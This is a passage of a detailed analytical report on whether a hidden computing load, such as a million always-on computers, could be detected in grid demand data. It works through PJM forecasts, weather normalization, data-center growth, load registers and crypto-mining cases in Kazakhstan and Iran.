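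Comparing days with the same weather avoids the need for a model but doesn't remove the problem. The days in this table come from the same presentation. The temperature-humidity index combines temperature and humidity into one measure of heat stress.

| Day | Average temperature (°F) | Temperature-humidity index | Peak load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2013 | 93 | 83 | 157.5 |
| July 25, 2016 | 93 | 83 | 150.2 |
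| July 16, 2024 | 93 | 83 | 152.6 |
| June 23, 2025 | 95 | 84 | 160.2 |
| July 1, 2026 | 95 | 84 | 161.6 |
| July 3, 2026 | 95 | 84 | 159.4 |

Peak load rose by 1.4 GW between June 23, 2025 and July 1, 2026, in apparently identical weather. Using July 3, 2026 instead of July 1 gives a fall of 0.8 GW. July 3 was the Friday before a Saturday Independence Day, which explains part of the difference. PJM also called for about 5 GW of reductions from customers that day, and it is unclear how much of this the July 3 figure adds back. Peak load on the 2013 and 2016 days differs by 7.3 GW, so the two weather measures leave a lot unexplained. Load also depends on how long the heat has lasted, since buildings warm up over several days.

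Extreme weather is harder still, because the model has few similar days to learn from. PJM simulates its forecasts with weather from as far back as 1994, and its 2025 supplement describes the 1994 weather as far outside the observations used to build the model. PJM considered adding two cold-weather variables to the 2025 forecast, but they raised the extreme winter peaks, so it left them out pending review and scaled down the winter values that came from 1994 weather. Two reasonable versions of the model would have given different normalized loads.

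The record temperatures of July 2026 raised a similar difficulty. Dajewski lists "possible saturation" among the forecasting challenges, presumably meaning that demand rises more slowly once most air conditioners are running. A model that missed this would predict too much load, and a hidden load could make up the difference unnoticed.

Normalization errors are smaller in mild weather and in off-peak hours, and PJM's experience suggests that gradual growth shows up there before the peaks. The data company Grid Status notes in *Early Season Heat Stressed The Eastern Interconnection* (2025), a blog post on the June 2025 heat wave, that PJM's ten highest summer peaks before the heat wave all dated from 2013 or earlier. Off-peak load had meanwhile risen by more than 4 GW in six years, or about 0.7 GW a year. The company traced the growth to the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion, where much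 of it came from known data centers.

### Predicted and actual seasonal peaks

Raw peaks are a poor guide to growth because they also vary with the weather. PJM's summer peak was 147,000 MW in 2023 and about 152,700 MW in 2024, according to The Intelligencer's *PJM Forecast Shows It's Ready for Summer Demand* (2025). It reached 160,649 MW in 2025 and a preliminary 168,158 MW in 2026, about 21 GW above 2023. PJM's forecast peak for normal weather rose much less between 2025 and 2026, from about 154,000 MW to about 156,400 MW.

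The 2025 peak was 6,650 MW above the forecast, but PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks* puts the normalized peak at 153,870 MW, within 150 MW of the rounded forecast. This suggests that the June heat wave caused nearly all of the error and unexpected growth almost none. This evidence is limited because the normalized figure also comes from a PJM model run, according to PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026). If that model overstated the effect of heat, normalization would remove some real growth along with the weather.

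In 2026 the forecast missed by more, about 11,760 MW or 7.5%. The average temperature that day was the highest PJM had recorded. ReliabilityFirst notes that the peak came within 1 GW of the 90/10 forecast of 169,126 MW, the level that load should exceed in only one summer out of ten. The peak stayed about 970 MW below that level even though record heat might have been expected to push it higher, which gives no sign of a large unforecast load. However, the approaching holiday and saturation could each have lowered demand by more than 970 MW.

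The size of the 2026 record also depends on what PJM counts. Metered load peaked at 162,713 MW. The higher figure is an *unrestricted* peak, which adds back the load that customers cut at PJM's request. A PJM spokesperson told S&P Global that the added load was an estimate that would take 60 days to confirm. The two figures differ by about 5,400 MW, eighteen times the draw of the million computers. For June 24, 2025, Dajewski's table gives a peak of 158.1 GW and PJM's list of that summer's highest hours gives 160.6 GW, probably for the same reason.

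The recorded winter peak can fall while underlying load grows. PJM's peak fell by 4,760 MW, from 143,336 MW in the winter of 2024/25 to 138,575 MW the next winter, even though PJM estimated that underlying load had grown by about 2,000 MW. PJM's *Winter 2025/26 RTO Coincident Peaks* gives a normalized peak of 138,940 MW for the second winter, 1.3% above the average of that winter's five highest peaks.

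*Load at Play* (Nieboer, 2026) reports that load on the ERCOT grid in Texas reached a preliminary record of 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, more than 5.5 GW above the previous official record. Nieboer, an energy analyst, thinks some large users were probably cutting their consumption, discharging batteries or generating their own power that day to reduce their transmission charges. If so, the recorded peak understated underlying demand by an unknown amount.

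A single seasonal peak is enough to detect only a very large load. The 90/10 forecast for summer 2026 was 12,700 MW above the forecast for normal weather. If peaks are normally distributed, the 90% level is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 9,900 MW. Multiplying this by the usual 2.49 gives a detection threshold of about 25 GW.

Annual energy use is a better measure because a full year averages out hot and cold spells. US electricity output in the hottest week of summer 2026 was 7.7% higher than in the same week of 2025, but output over 52 weeks rose only 2.3%, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026). In the Mid-Atlantic, output rose 11.3% over the week and 0.6% over the 52 weeks. That annual growth averages about 300 MW, as much as the million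 computers would draw, and it still includes the effect of any difference in weather between the two years.

### Ordinary growth and the threshold for one year

An analyst using the frozen model has to subtract growth from known causes, and the estimate for each cause is uncertain. PJM's revisions give some idea of the uncertainty. Between its 2025 and 2026 forecasts, PJM cut its estimate for summer 2027 by about 3,700 MW, or 2.3%, and for winter 2027 by about 5,800 MW, according to Mooney's 2026 presentation. If the analyst had kept the 2025 forecast as a baseline for 2027, actual load might nearly match it because a hidden load of 3 GW was making up most of a shortfall in ordinary demand.

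According to the American Public Power Association, lower expectations for large loads reduced the forecast for summer 2026 by 0.7%, or about 1,100 MW. The economic outlook reduced it by 0.5%, or 780 MW, and electric vehicles by 0.1%, or 160 MW. Large loads, mostly data centers, need separate treatment because they are growing so fast.

Heat pumps, solar panels and efficiency also affect demand. The sizes below are calculated from round assumptions and show how much of each change would match or cancel the load from the million computers on a grid with 30 million homes.

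| Change | Amount | Effect on load |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 720,000 cars using 10 kWh a day | +300 MW on average, often at night |
| Heat pumps replacing gas furnaces | 100,000 homes drawing 3 kW each | +300 MW on a cold morning, little in spring |
| Rooftop solar | 2,000 MW of panels averaging 15% of capacity | −300 MW on average, none at night |
| More efficient appliances | 10 W saved in every home | −300 MW in every hour |

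Efficiency is the hardest of these to distinguish from computers that never switch off, because both can affect every hour equally. PJM tracks 20 kinds of household electricity use, and computers fall under miscellaneous appliances because they have no category of their own. In 1998, miscellaneous appliances made up about a fifth of the household use that doesn't depend on weather. They now make up about half, partly because other uses have shrunk. A gradual rise in home computing would therefore add to a category that forecasters already expect to be large.

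A threshold can be derived by comparing the last 90 days of a year with the same 90 days a year earlier, using the frozen model to correct for weather. The table lists the uncertainties for the 100 GW grid as standard deviations.

| Source of uncertainty | Size (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daily errors in the two 90-day averages | 305 | threshold formula, daily error of 1,500 MW and r = 0.3 |
| Economic activity | 500 | PJM's revision of 0.5% |
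| Weather normalization | 300 | assumed |
| Heat pumps, solar and efficiency | 200 | assumed |
| Electric vehicles | 100 | PJM's revision of 0.1% |
| Combined | 695 | square root of the sum of squares |

The threshold for the average load over the 90 days is 2.49 × 695 ≈ 1,730 MW. A load that grows steadily from zero over a year averages 88% of its final size in the last 90 days, so it must reach about 2.0 GW by the end of the year to be detected. If whole years were compared, the load would have to reach 3.2 GW, because it averages only half its final size over its first year.

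On these assumptions, the test would detect the load that grows by 3.65 GW a year but not the million computers, whose 300 MW is less than half of the combined uncertainty. Better economic data would help only moderately. Halving the largest entry in the table lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.5 GW. The result is a rough guide to scale because it uses a single PJM revision as a standard deviation, and those revisions apply to the summer peak rather than to the 90-day average. It also leaves out uncertainty about data centers.

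Waiting longer helps most when the errors in the estimates vary from year to year. Over three years, the smallest detectable growth rate falls to about 1.0 GW a year if each year's errors are independent, but only to about 1.6 GW a year if they all point the same way, as when the analyst keeps misjudging the same trend. A faster rise, like Kazakhstan's when cryptocurrency miners moved there, leaves less time for ordinary trends to distort the comparison.

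### Supply compared with billed sales

Another test compares the electricity that enters the network with the electricity that customers pay for:

supply = billed sales + normal network losses + unbilled use

Unbilled use includes theft, faulty meters and unmetered equipment such as some street lights. An analyst estimates normal losses from earlier years, subtracts them and billed use from total supply, and looks for a rise in the remainder. If the 100 GW grid normally loses 5% of its supply, delivering 300 MW to the million computers takes about 316 MW.

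| | Supply (MW) | Billed sales (MW) | Gap (MW) | Gap as a share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Million computers, electricity paid for | 100,316 | 95,300 | 5,016 | 5.0% |
| Million computers, electricity stolen | 100,316 | 95,000 | 5,316 | 5.3% |

The test can only detect power that bypasses the meter. If the owners pay their bills, their consumption raises supply and sales together, and the gap between the two stays at its normal share. The test would therefore miss even 10 GW of paid-for computing.

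Stolen power widens the gap between supply and sales, but other things change it too. Losses in wires rise with the square of the current, so the share lost is higher in a year with more extreme weather. Utilities also read meters on different days of the month, so monthly sales don't cover quite the same days as monthly supply. If sales lag by one day and load is 6 GW higher at the end of the month than at the start, the monthly gap changes by about 200 MW. Using annual totals nearly removes this problem. If the normal loss rate varied by 0.2 percentage points from year to year, the test could detect only thefts of about 500 MW or more.

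Sales data are also useful because they are divided into residential, commercial and industrial customers. PJM fits separate models to each sector's monthly sales. If the frozen model shows an unexplained gap of 2 GW and industrial sales have risen by the same amount, new factories are a likelier cause than computers in homes. If the million computers were all in homes, they would add an average of 10 W to each of 30 million households, or about 7 kWh a month. That is 0.8% of the demand of a household that uses 900 kWh a month, compared with 0.3% of the grid's total load, but household demand also depends more on the weather.

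Sales data arrive late. The sector models behind PJM's January 2026 forecast used sales only up to the end of 2024, so a load that began growing in early 2025 would have had a year to build up before it entered the models.

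## Allowing for data-center growth since 2023

The one-year threshold of 2.0 GW leaves out data centers, the largest source of new demand on many American grids. If the analyst's figure for known data centers is 2 GW too low, the comparison with a frozen model will wrongly show 2 GW of hidden load.

### Estimated load, measured load and requests to connect

US data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That is an average load of 20 GW, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The laboratory expects the share to reach 6.7 to 12% by 2028, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power* (2026), which argues for compulsory reporting. The EIA forecasts that US power plants will generate almost 4,390 TWh in 2026,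 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). At that level of generation, the projected shares correspond to about 34 and 60 GW. The difference is nearly ninety times the load of the million computers.

A newer estimate covers only hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that mostly serve cloud and internet companies. Researchers led from Harvard located 403 of them and converted their power capacity into likely consumption. Aldern's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports the result as about 82 TWh a year, or 9.4 GW on average. This is consistent with Lawrence Berkeley's 176 TWh, which also includes smaller sites, down to the server rooms of small businesses. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh for the year to April 2025, so the estimate could be off by about 20% either way, even though the largest sites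 are the easiest to find.

Both figures come from models. The best public source for metered load is PJM, whose utilities submit the actual consumption of their large customers. At the July 2025 peak, data centers in the four zones with published records drew 8,167 MW, according to PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report*. That is about 5% of PJM's highest load that summer. PJM's total data-center load is higher, since utilities in several other zones supplied no history.

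Less is known so far about data-center load in Texas. EIA expected the Texas grid to lead US growth in electricity demand in 2026, but that forecast does not separate out data centers. That year ERCOT sent a survey of over 250 questions to more than 400 data-center projects. It planned to present the findings to the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

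Requests to connect are a poor substitute for metered load. A developer may apply to several utilities for the same building, and the American Public Power Association reports that PJM and its members discussed making utilities ask customers about such duplicates. Some projects also never open. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Energy asked for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". An analyst who subtracted every requested megawatt would subtract load that does not exist, and could therefore miss a real hidden load.

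### When the growth appeared in demand data

Data-center growth is a useful test of the method because the answer is known. According to EIA, as reported in Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand* (2026), US electricity demand was flat from 2010 to 2019, and generation has risen by about 2% a year since 2021. EIA expects growth in 2026 and 2027, mainly because of large computing centers.

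National electricity demand was a poor place to look for these loads. TechRadar reports that hyperscale consumption is now at least two to three times comparable estimates for 2018. That implies growth of roughly 5 to 6 GW in six or seven years, or less than 1 GW a year, on a national load averaging about 457 GW. EIA's forecasts change by much more. In March 2026 it expected generation to grow by 1.2% that year and 3.1% the next. By November it expected 2.7% and 1.2%. The change for 2026 alone equals about 7 GW of average load. A hot summer may account for part of it, but a forecast that can shift this much in eight months is not a reliable baseline for detecting a load that grows by 1 GW a year.

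PJM's total load was somewhat better for detecting this growth. Grid Status found that off-peak load there grew by about 0.7 GW a year in the six years to 2025. Extended to six years, the earlier yearly calculation gives a smallest detectable growth rate of about 0.7 GW a year if each year's errors are independent, and 1.6 GW a year if they are all in the same direction. Known data centers, the fastest-growing load on the largest US grid, would therefore have been at the limit of detection after six years.

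Data-center growth was much clearer in smaller areas. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025, according to an analysis for the state that Aldern cites. If all other customers' use had stayed constant, the state's total sales would have grown by 26%. The same analysis ties about 96% of the growth in sales from 2020 to 2025 to data centers. With other demand nearly flat, an analyst with a frozen model of Oregon would have found a large unexplained rise within a few years. Data centers are just as concentrated in Virginia, where Dominion estimates that they bought 28% of the electricity its subsidiary sold in a year.

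The cause still could not have been identified from the totals, because sales data don't separate data centers from office blocks or hospitals. Grid Status could connect the PJM growth to data centers because people already knew that they were in Dominion's zone, and Dominion's 28% is the utility's own estimate of sales to its customers. If the extra load had come from computers in ordinary homes, nobody would have had such records.

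### How PJM adjusts its forecasts for large loads

None of the inputs to PJM's long-term model would predict a data center, so PJM adds a *large-load adjustment* for each zone. The process has four steps:

1. Each year, utilities send PJM the large changes in load that they know about.
2. PJM judges how big each change is, how likely it is, and whether the model already includes it.
3. For the next three years, PJM counts only "firm" projects, for which the customer has a construction commitment or an agreement for electric service.
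4. For later years, PJM also counts projects without such documents, but reduces their load according to the chance that they will be completed.

The most important check for an analyst is for double counting. If a data center will eventually draw 500 MW, and 200 MW of that is already in the history used to fit the model, adding 500 MW to the forecast produces a total of 700 MW. PJM avoids this by first removing reported data-center load from the history. A forecast can also leave load out. In September 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, was concerned that PJM's measure of near-term growth could miss new large loads already in its baseline forecast, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

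PJM published its first accuracy report on these adjustments in May 2026. It compares the load that PJM forecast in January 2025 for July 2025 with the load that utilities later reported. The table gives the error as actual minus forecast.

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Error as a share of actual load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia | 4,970 | 5,563 | +593 | +10.7% |
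| American Electric Power, Ohio and nearby states | 1,761 | 1,726 | −35 | −2.0% |
| Commonwealth Edison, northern Illinois | 546 | 623 | +77 | +12.4% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas, New Jersey | 289 | 255 | −34 | −13.3% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +601 | +7.4% |

The forecast was 601 MW too low, even though it was only half a year old and the data centers were known. An analyst who subtracted the forecast from PJM's load would have found an apparent hidden load twice that of the million computers. Nearly all of the error came from Dominion's zone.

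The comparison omits three zones whose utilities provided no history, for which PJM had forecast another 157 MW, and Baltimore, for which PJM had forecast 12 MW but withholds the actual figure. Boyd also cautions that the forecasts may include more than data centers. In the 2026 forecast, Dominion's adjustment also covers a voltage program, and New Jersey's also covers the electrification of a port.

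One year of results cannot show whether PJM usually forecasts too little demand. The industry's history suggests that forecasts can also be too high for a long time. *Your Grid Has a New Neighbor* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) recounts how American utilities in the 1970s kept assuming that demand would grow as it had for two decades, and spent billions on power plants for demand that never came.

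### How the long-term forecast changed

PJM's 2021 forecast projected that its summer peak would grow by an average of 0.3% a year over ten years. The 2025 edition raised this to 3.1%, and the 2026 edition to 3.6%. At 0.3% a year, the 156,400 MW peak that PJM forecast for summer 2026 would grow by less than 5,000 MW in ten years. PJM now expects it to grow by nearly 66,000 MW.

Data centers explain almost all of the change. PJM told FERC that its 2025 forecast shows peak demand rising by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, including 30 GW from data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Everything else adds 2 GW over the six years, or about 0.2% a year, which is close to the old forecast. That is about 330 MW a year, only slightly more than the million computers would draw.

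Near-term forecasts moved in the other direction. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, PJM cut the expected summer peak by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026). Some of this came from the stricter rule on firm projects. When PJM drops a project because its paperwork is incomplete, the forecast falls by hundreds of megawatts even though actual load has not changed. An analyst using these forecasts as a baseline would have to separate these rule changes from changes in expected load.

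Growth is also spreading to new areas. Dominion's zone had 68% of the reported large load in July 2025. PJM expects the zone's share to fall to 36% by 2030 and 33% by 2035, as data centers open in Illinois, Ohio, Pennsylvania and elsewhere. In the 2026 forecast, 14 zones have adjustments for data centers. This spread weakens comparisons between zones, because each year fewer zones will be without new computing load.

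### Adding data centers to the noise floor

Take the 100 GW grid again and suppose that 20 GW of its load comes from known data centers, which happens to be the 2023 average for the whole country. If the analyst knows that figure to within 10%, treated as one standard deviation, the uncertainty is 2,000 MW. The other uncertainties in the one-year comparison came to 695 MW. If the two are independent, they combine as

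$$\sqrt{695^2 + 2{,}000^2} \approx 2{,}120 \text{ MW}$$

Multiplying by 2.49 gives a threshold of 5.3 GW for the average load over the last 90 days of the year. To be detected, a load that grows steadily from zero would have to reach about 6.0 GW, the power draw of 20 million computers, by the end of the year. That is three times the 2.0 GW needed without any uncertainty about data centers.

The 10% is an assumption, but the evidence doesn't suggest it is too high. PJM's forecast for known data centers missed by 7.4% in total and by 10 to 13% in three of four zones. The Harvard-led estimate has a range of about 20% either way. Replacing the 10% with PJM's 7.4% would give a threshold of 4.6 GW.

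The result also depends on whether the error stays the same from year to year. Suppose that known data centers grow from 16 to 20 GW and that the records always miss 10% of their load. Recorded growth is then 3.6 GW instead of 4.0 GW, an error of only 400 MW, and the threshold is 2.3 GW. If the errors in the two years are independent, they combine to about 2,560 MW and raise the threshold to 7.5 GW. A change between the two years in how utilities count data centers would distort the comparison in the same way as a change in the definition of load.

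Data-center growth also complicates tests for a sudden load. PJM's forecast of 30 GW in six years averages 5 GW a year, or about 14 MW a day. At that pace, known data centers add as much load every 22 days as the million computers would. A test that compares one month with the next would find about 400 MW of growth without any hidden load, so the analyst has to subtract a month-by-month record of known data-center load even when looking for a load that appeared on one day.

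### What utilities and companies report

The notice for a new EIA survey states that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use. Companies give utilities their expected peak demand when they apply for a connection, but this is a poor guide to how much they draw on an ordinary day. Company-wide reports also help little. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of thirteen large operators, of which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from their other operations.

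EIA tried to close the gap in 2024 by using emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two mining companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. In March 2026 it began three pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking 196 companies about at least one data center each. EIA's administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the answers were voluntary and would not be official statistics, but would help the agency design a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

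On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a national survey of every data center whose computing equipment is designed for 1 MW or more. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice leaves open whether companies would have to respond, and EIA would publish only totals. On December 1, Congress passed a bill that requires EIA to add computing sites to the form on which utilities report their sales, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A separate bill, introduced in the House in June and sent to committee, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

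PJM now has a register of its own. Since October 12, 2026, its utilities have had to report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The threshold is 50 MW. FERC accepted the register but rejected PJM's plan to cut off new large loads first in a shortage, partly because the plan intruded on states' powers, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

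By early December, 95% of the projects surveyed by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had replied. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, and only six projects agreed when it asked for permission to release them. It then offered to publish each project's county instead of its exact coordinates. Outsiders will get only a total and a handful of individual figures.

The most urgent demand for data came from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about computing loads. Data centers can switch to backup power all at once when the voltage dips. In Virginia, 60 of them did so, and operators had to cut power-plant output quickly. Demand has dropped abruptly by about 1,500 MW on both the eastern US grid and ERCOT. Operators noticed these drops immediately,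 whereas the growth of the same load had taken years to show up in total demand.

NERC had already issued a lower-level alert in 2025. The replies showed that grid companies "generally did not have sufficient processes, procedures, or methods" for dealing with computing loads. Their first action under the Level 3 alert is to collect detailed information about these loads. But NERC's rules apply to companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and data centers are customers, so their owners did not have to comply. Most data centers had no real-time monitoring, and investigators had to work from recordings taken nearby. According to 商傳媒, NERC has since sent FERC a proposed standard for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more.

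Other countries have the same problem. The UN Economic Commission for Europe warns that regulators lack information about how large facilities use power in real time, according to UN News' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*. The International Energy Agency expects data centers' global electricity consumption to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

### How much a complete register would help

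A register of large loads doesn't list a dispersed load, but it reduces the uncertainty about everything else. How much it helps depends on the size of the smallest sites it covers. The table shows this for the 100 GW grid with 20 GW of known data centers, assuming that the demand of metered sites is known to within 1% and that of the others to within 10%.

| What the analyst has | Uncertainty about known data centers (MW) | Smallest detectable load that grows over a year (GW) |
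|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| Register of sites of 50 MW or more, covering half the load | 1,005 | 3.5 |
| Register of sites of 1 MW or more, covering 95% of the load | 215 | 2.1 |
| Exact figures for every data center | 0 | 2.0 |

The one-half figure in the second row is a reasonable guess. The 403 hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study use less than half of Lawrence Berkeley's national total for data-center electricity use in 2023. Their average draw is about 23 MW, so many might fall below a 50 MW cutoff unless the register lists neighboring buildings as one site.

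A good register would lower the threshold by about two thirds, from 6.0 to 2.1 GW. Covering the last small sites would barely lower it further, because uncertainty about the economy and the weather would still keep it at 2.0 GW. The load from the million computers would still be far too small to detect.

The register may not help at all if it records only the peak demand that customers requested, even if it lists every site. Suppose the requested peaks add up to 20 GW and data centers draw between 60 and 80% of that on average. The known load is then between 12 and 16 GW, and the analyst is back to an uncertainty of about 2 GW either way.

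On-site generation causes another error. *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, from the Institute for Energy Research, cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of at least 46 US data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, that generate their own power or plan to. Most of that capacity must be planned rather than operating, since all US data centers together drew about 20 GW in 2023. If a data center uses 1,000 MW and generates 600 MW of that itself, an analyst whose register lists its full consumption will subtract 600 MW too much, enough to cancel a hidden load of two million computers. The register therefore has to record what each site takes from the grid. The analyst should leave out sites with no grid connection, because they do not appear in demand data.

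Registers also go out of date quickly. EIA's proposed survey would collect figures for the previous year, and PJM published the actual data-center load for July 2025 ten months later. At the average pace that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030, known data centers would grow by about 4 GW in ten months. An analyst who subtracted a ten-month-old register without updating it would be off by twice the 2 GW that the register was supposed to remove.

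## Checking the threshold against known computing loads

Data centers grew slowly enough that they barely showed up in national demand figures. Some other computing loads appeared within months or disappeared within days. Most of the documented ones were cryptocurrency miners, computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment in bitcoin or another currency. Analysts can estimate a mining network's *hash rate*, the number of attempts it makes per second, without grid data, which gives them a second way to estimate the load.

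The thresholds for the 100 GW grid can be applied to these cases as percentages of mean load. The smallest detectable sudden change is 3.7% after one day, 1.9% after a week and 0.93% after 30 days. A load that grows over a year has to reach 2.0% to be detectable, ignoring uncertainty about data centers. The same test applies to drops, with the sign reversed. Smaller grids usually have larger percentage errors, so the upper thresholds for Kazakhstan and Iran assume errors twice as large.

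| Case | Mean load (GW) | Change attributed to computing (MW) | Time it took | Smallest detectable change (MW) | Visible in demand data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | 13 | 750–1,080 | ten months | 260–520 | yes |
| Iran, 2019 | about 40 | 2,800 | a year (assumed) | 800–1,600 | yes |
| Iran, June 2025 | about 40 | 2,400 | days | 770–1,540 after a week | yes |
| Iran, January 2026 | about 40 | 930 | days | 770–1,540 after a week | borderline |
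| Ethereum, estimated PJM share, 2022 | 99 | 200–560 | mostly one day | 930 after 30 days | no known report |
| Texas, August 18, 2025 | 84 (at the peak) | 3,151 | hours | 6,000 in one day's peak hour | only with separate records |

### Kazakhstan, 2021

On November 5, 2021, Kazakhstan's vice minister of energy, Murat Zhurebekov, said that electricity consumption had grown by about 8%, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW, in ten months, compared with no more than 1 to 2% a year historically. He attributed the increase to cryptocurrency miners, mainly unregistered ones (The Astana Times, *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*, 2021). Subtracting ordinary growth leaves about 750 to 1,080 MW, which is above even the higher threshold of 520 MW.

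The full-year figure was lower. Consumption in 2021 was 113.89 TWh, 6.1% more than in 2020 and equal to a mean load of 13.0 GW, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants* (2022). Growth had previously averaged 2% a year, which leaves about 4 percentage points, or 500 MW averaged over the year, unexplained.

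The two official figures are compatible if the 8% describes how far load had risen by the end of October. A load that climbed steadily to between 750 and 1,080 MW over ten months and then stayed there would average about 440 to 630 MW over the year. If the 8% compared January–October with the same months of 2020, consumption in November and December would have had to fall almost 3% below its 2020 level. That drop seems too large, even though the grid operator rationed power to miners that autumn.

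Some of the growth in 2021 may also have been recovery, because the comparison year, 2020, was the first year of the pandemic. If the pandemic lowered consumption in 2020 by 1%, the rebound would account for about 120 MW of the 500 MW.

Officials already had good reasons to suspect miners. China had just banned mining, and Kazakhstan was nearby and had cheap power. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures available that October, Kazakhstan's share of the world's bitcoin mining had risen from 6.17% in January to 18.1%. Data Center Dynamics (2021) cites a count of 87,849 machines brought in from China. At the energy minister's figure of 2.5 to 3 kW per machine, they would draw 220 to 260 MW, roughly a quarter of the growth in demand.

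Fifty mining centers were also operating legally and drew about 600 MW in total. The demand data do not distinguish their load from that of unregistered miners. If all 600 MW had been added during 2021, hidden machines would account for only 150 to 480 MW of the unexplained growth, which might be below the threshold. The energy ministry nevertheless estimated that illegal miners drew as much as 1,200 MW, equal to its upper estimate of the total increase in demand. That is possible only if some of the registered load was already running before 2021 or other demand fell.

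Consumption grew 12% in the southern zone of the grid, about twice the national rate. This suggests a concentrated load, though not necessarily mining. Luca Anceschi, a professor of Eurasian studies at Glasgow, suggested that blaming miners could distract from deeper problems with the grid. Three large power plants had gone into emergency shutdown that October, and a shortage caused by lost generation isn't evidence of extra demand. His objection is therefore more about the cause of the blackouts than the growth in consumption, which the annual figures confirm.

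### Iran's 7% rise in 2019

In mid-2019, Iranian authorities attributed a 7% rise in national electricity consumption to mining, according to the cryptocurrency site ChainCatcher. Iran's mean load is about 40 GW, judging from a later official statement that 2,000 MW was around 5% of consumption. At that load, a 7% rise is 2,800 MW, well above the 800 to 1,600 MW that the formula gives for one year's growth, though load was probably lower in 2019.

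A rise of 2,800 MW would be detectable, but miners can hardly have caused all of it. Mehr News Agency's *ضعف کشور در اعمال سیاستهای سلبی و ایجابی استخراج رمزارز* reports a later estimate by the research center of Iran's parliament that miners drew less than 800 MW in summer 2021, even on the most pessimistic assumptions. Even if mining had grown from nothing to that level two years earlier, it would have explained less than a third of the rise. Officials seized 221,163 machines between 2019 and 2021, with a combined draw of 621 MW, but those machines had not all been running at the same time.

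The 2019 case shows how a correct detection can lead to a wrong estimate of computing load. An analyst who found an unexplained 2,800 MW and knew that miners were arriving might attribute all of it to them, including any part caused by ordinary growth or weather.

### The June 2025 internet shutdown

Iran's internet shutdowns offer a more direct test of the threshold. Most miners work through a *pool*, a group that assigns work to each machine and divides the earnings. A machine that loses its connection stops receiving work, so mining load should fall sharply within hours of a shutdown.

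Iran's power consumption fell by 2,400 MW during the shutdown that accompanied the June 2025 war with Israel. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025) reports that Tavanir, the state power company, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline. Dividing the drop by the number of machines gives about 2.7 kW each, within the range of 2 to 3.5 kW that a Tavanir official gave for newer machines.

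The agreement says little, because other plausible wattages give very different counts:

| Assumed draw per machine (kW) | Basis | Machines needed for 2,400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | parliament's research center, 2026 | 1.7 million |
| 2.7 | Tavanir's 900,000 machines | 900,000 |
| 3.5 | machines seized since about 2020 | 690,000 |

The last wattage comes from ILNA's *برق مشترکان بدهکارِ استفادهکننده از برق غیرمجاز قطع میشود*, which reports that 291,108 seized machines together drew 1,018 MW. Before the war, the usual estimate was about 700,000 active machines. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) puts the number at three times the 240,000 seized by February, and IranWire also mentions 700,000. Tavanir may have calculated its higher count by dividing the 2,400 MW by an assumed wattage, in which case the 2.7 kW would just be that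 assumed wattage.

On a 40 GW grid, the threshold is 1,500 MW after one day and 770 MW after a week. Doubling the forecast errors raises these thresholds to 3,000 MW and 1,540 MW. The drop was large enough to detect with a week of data in either case.

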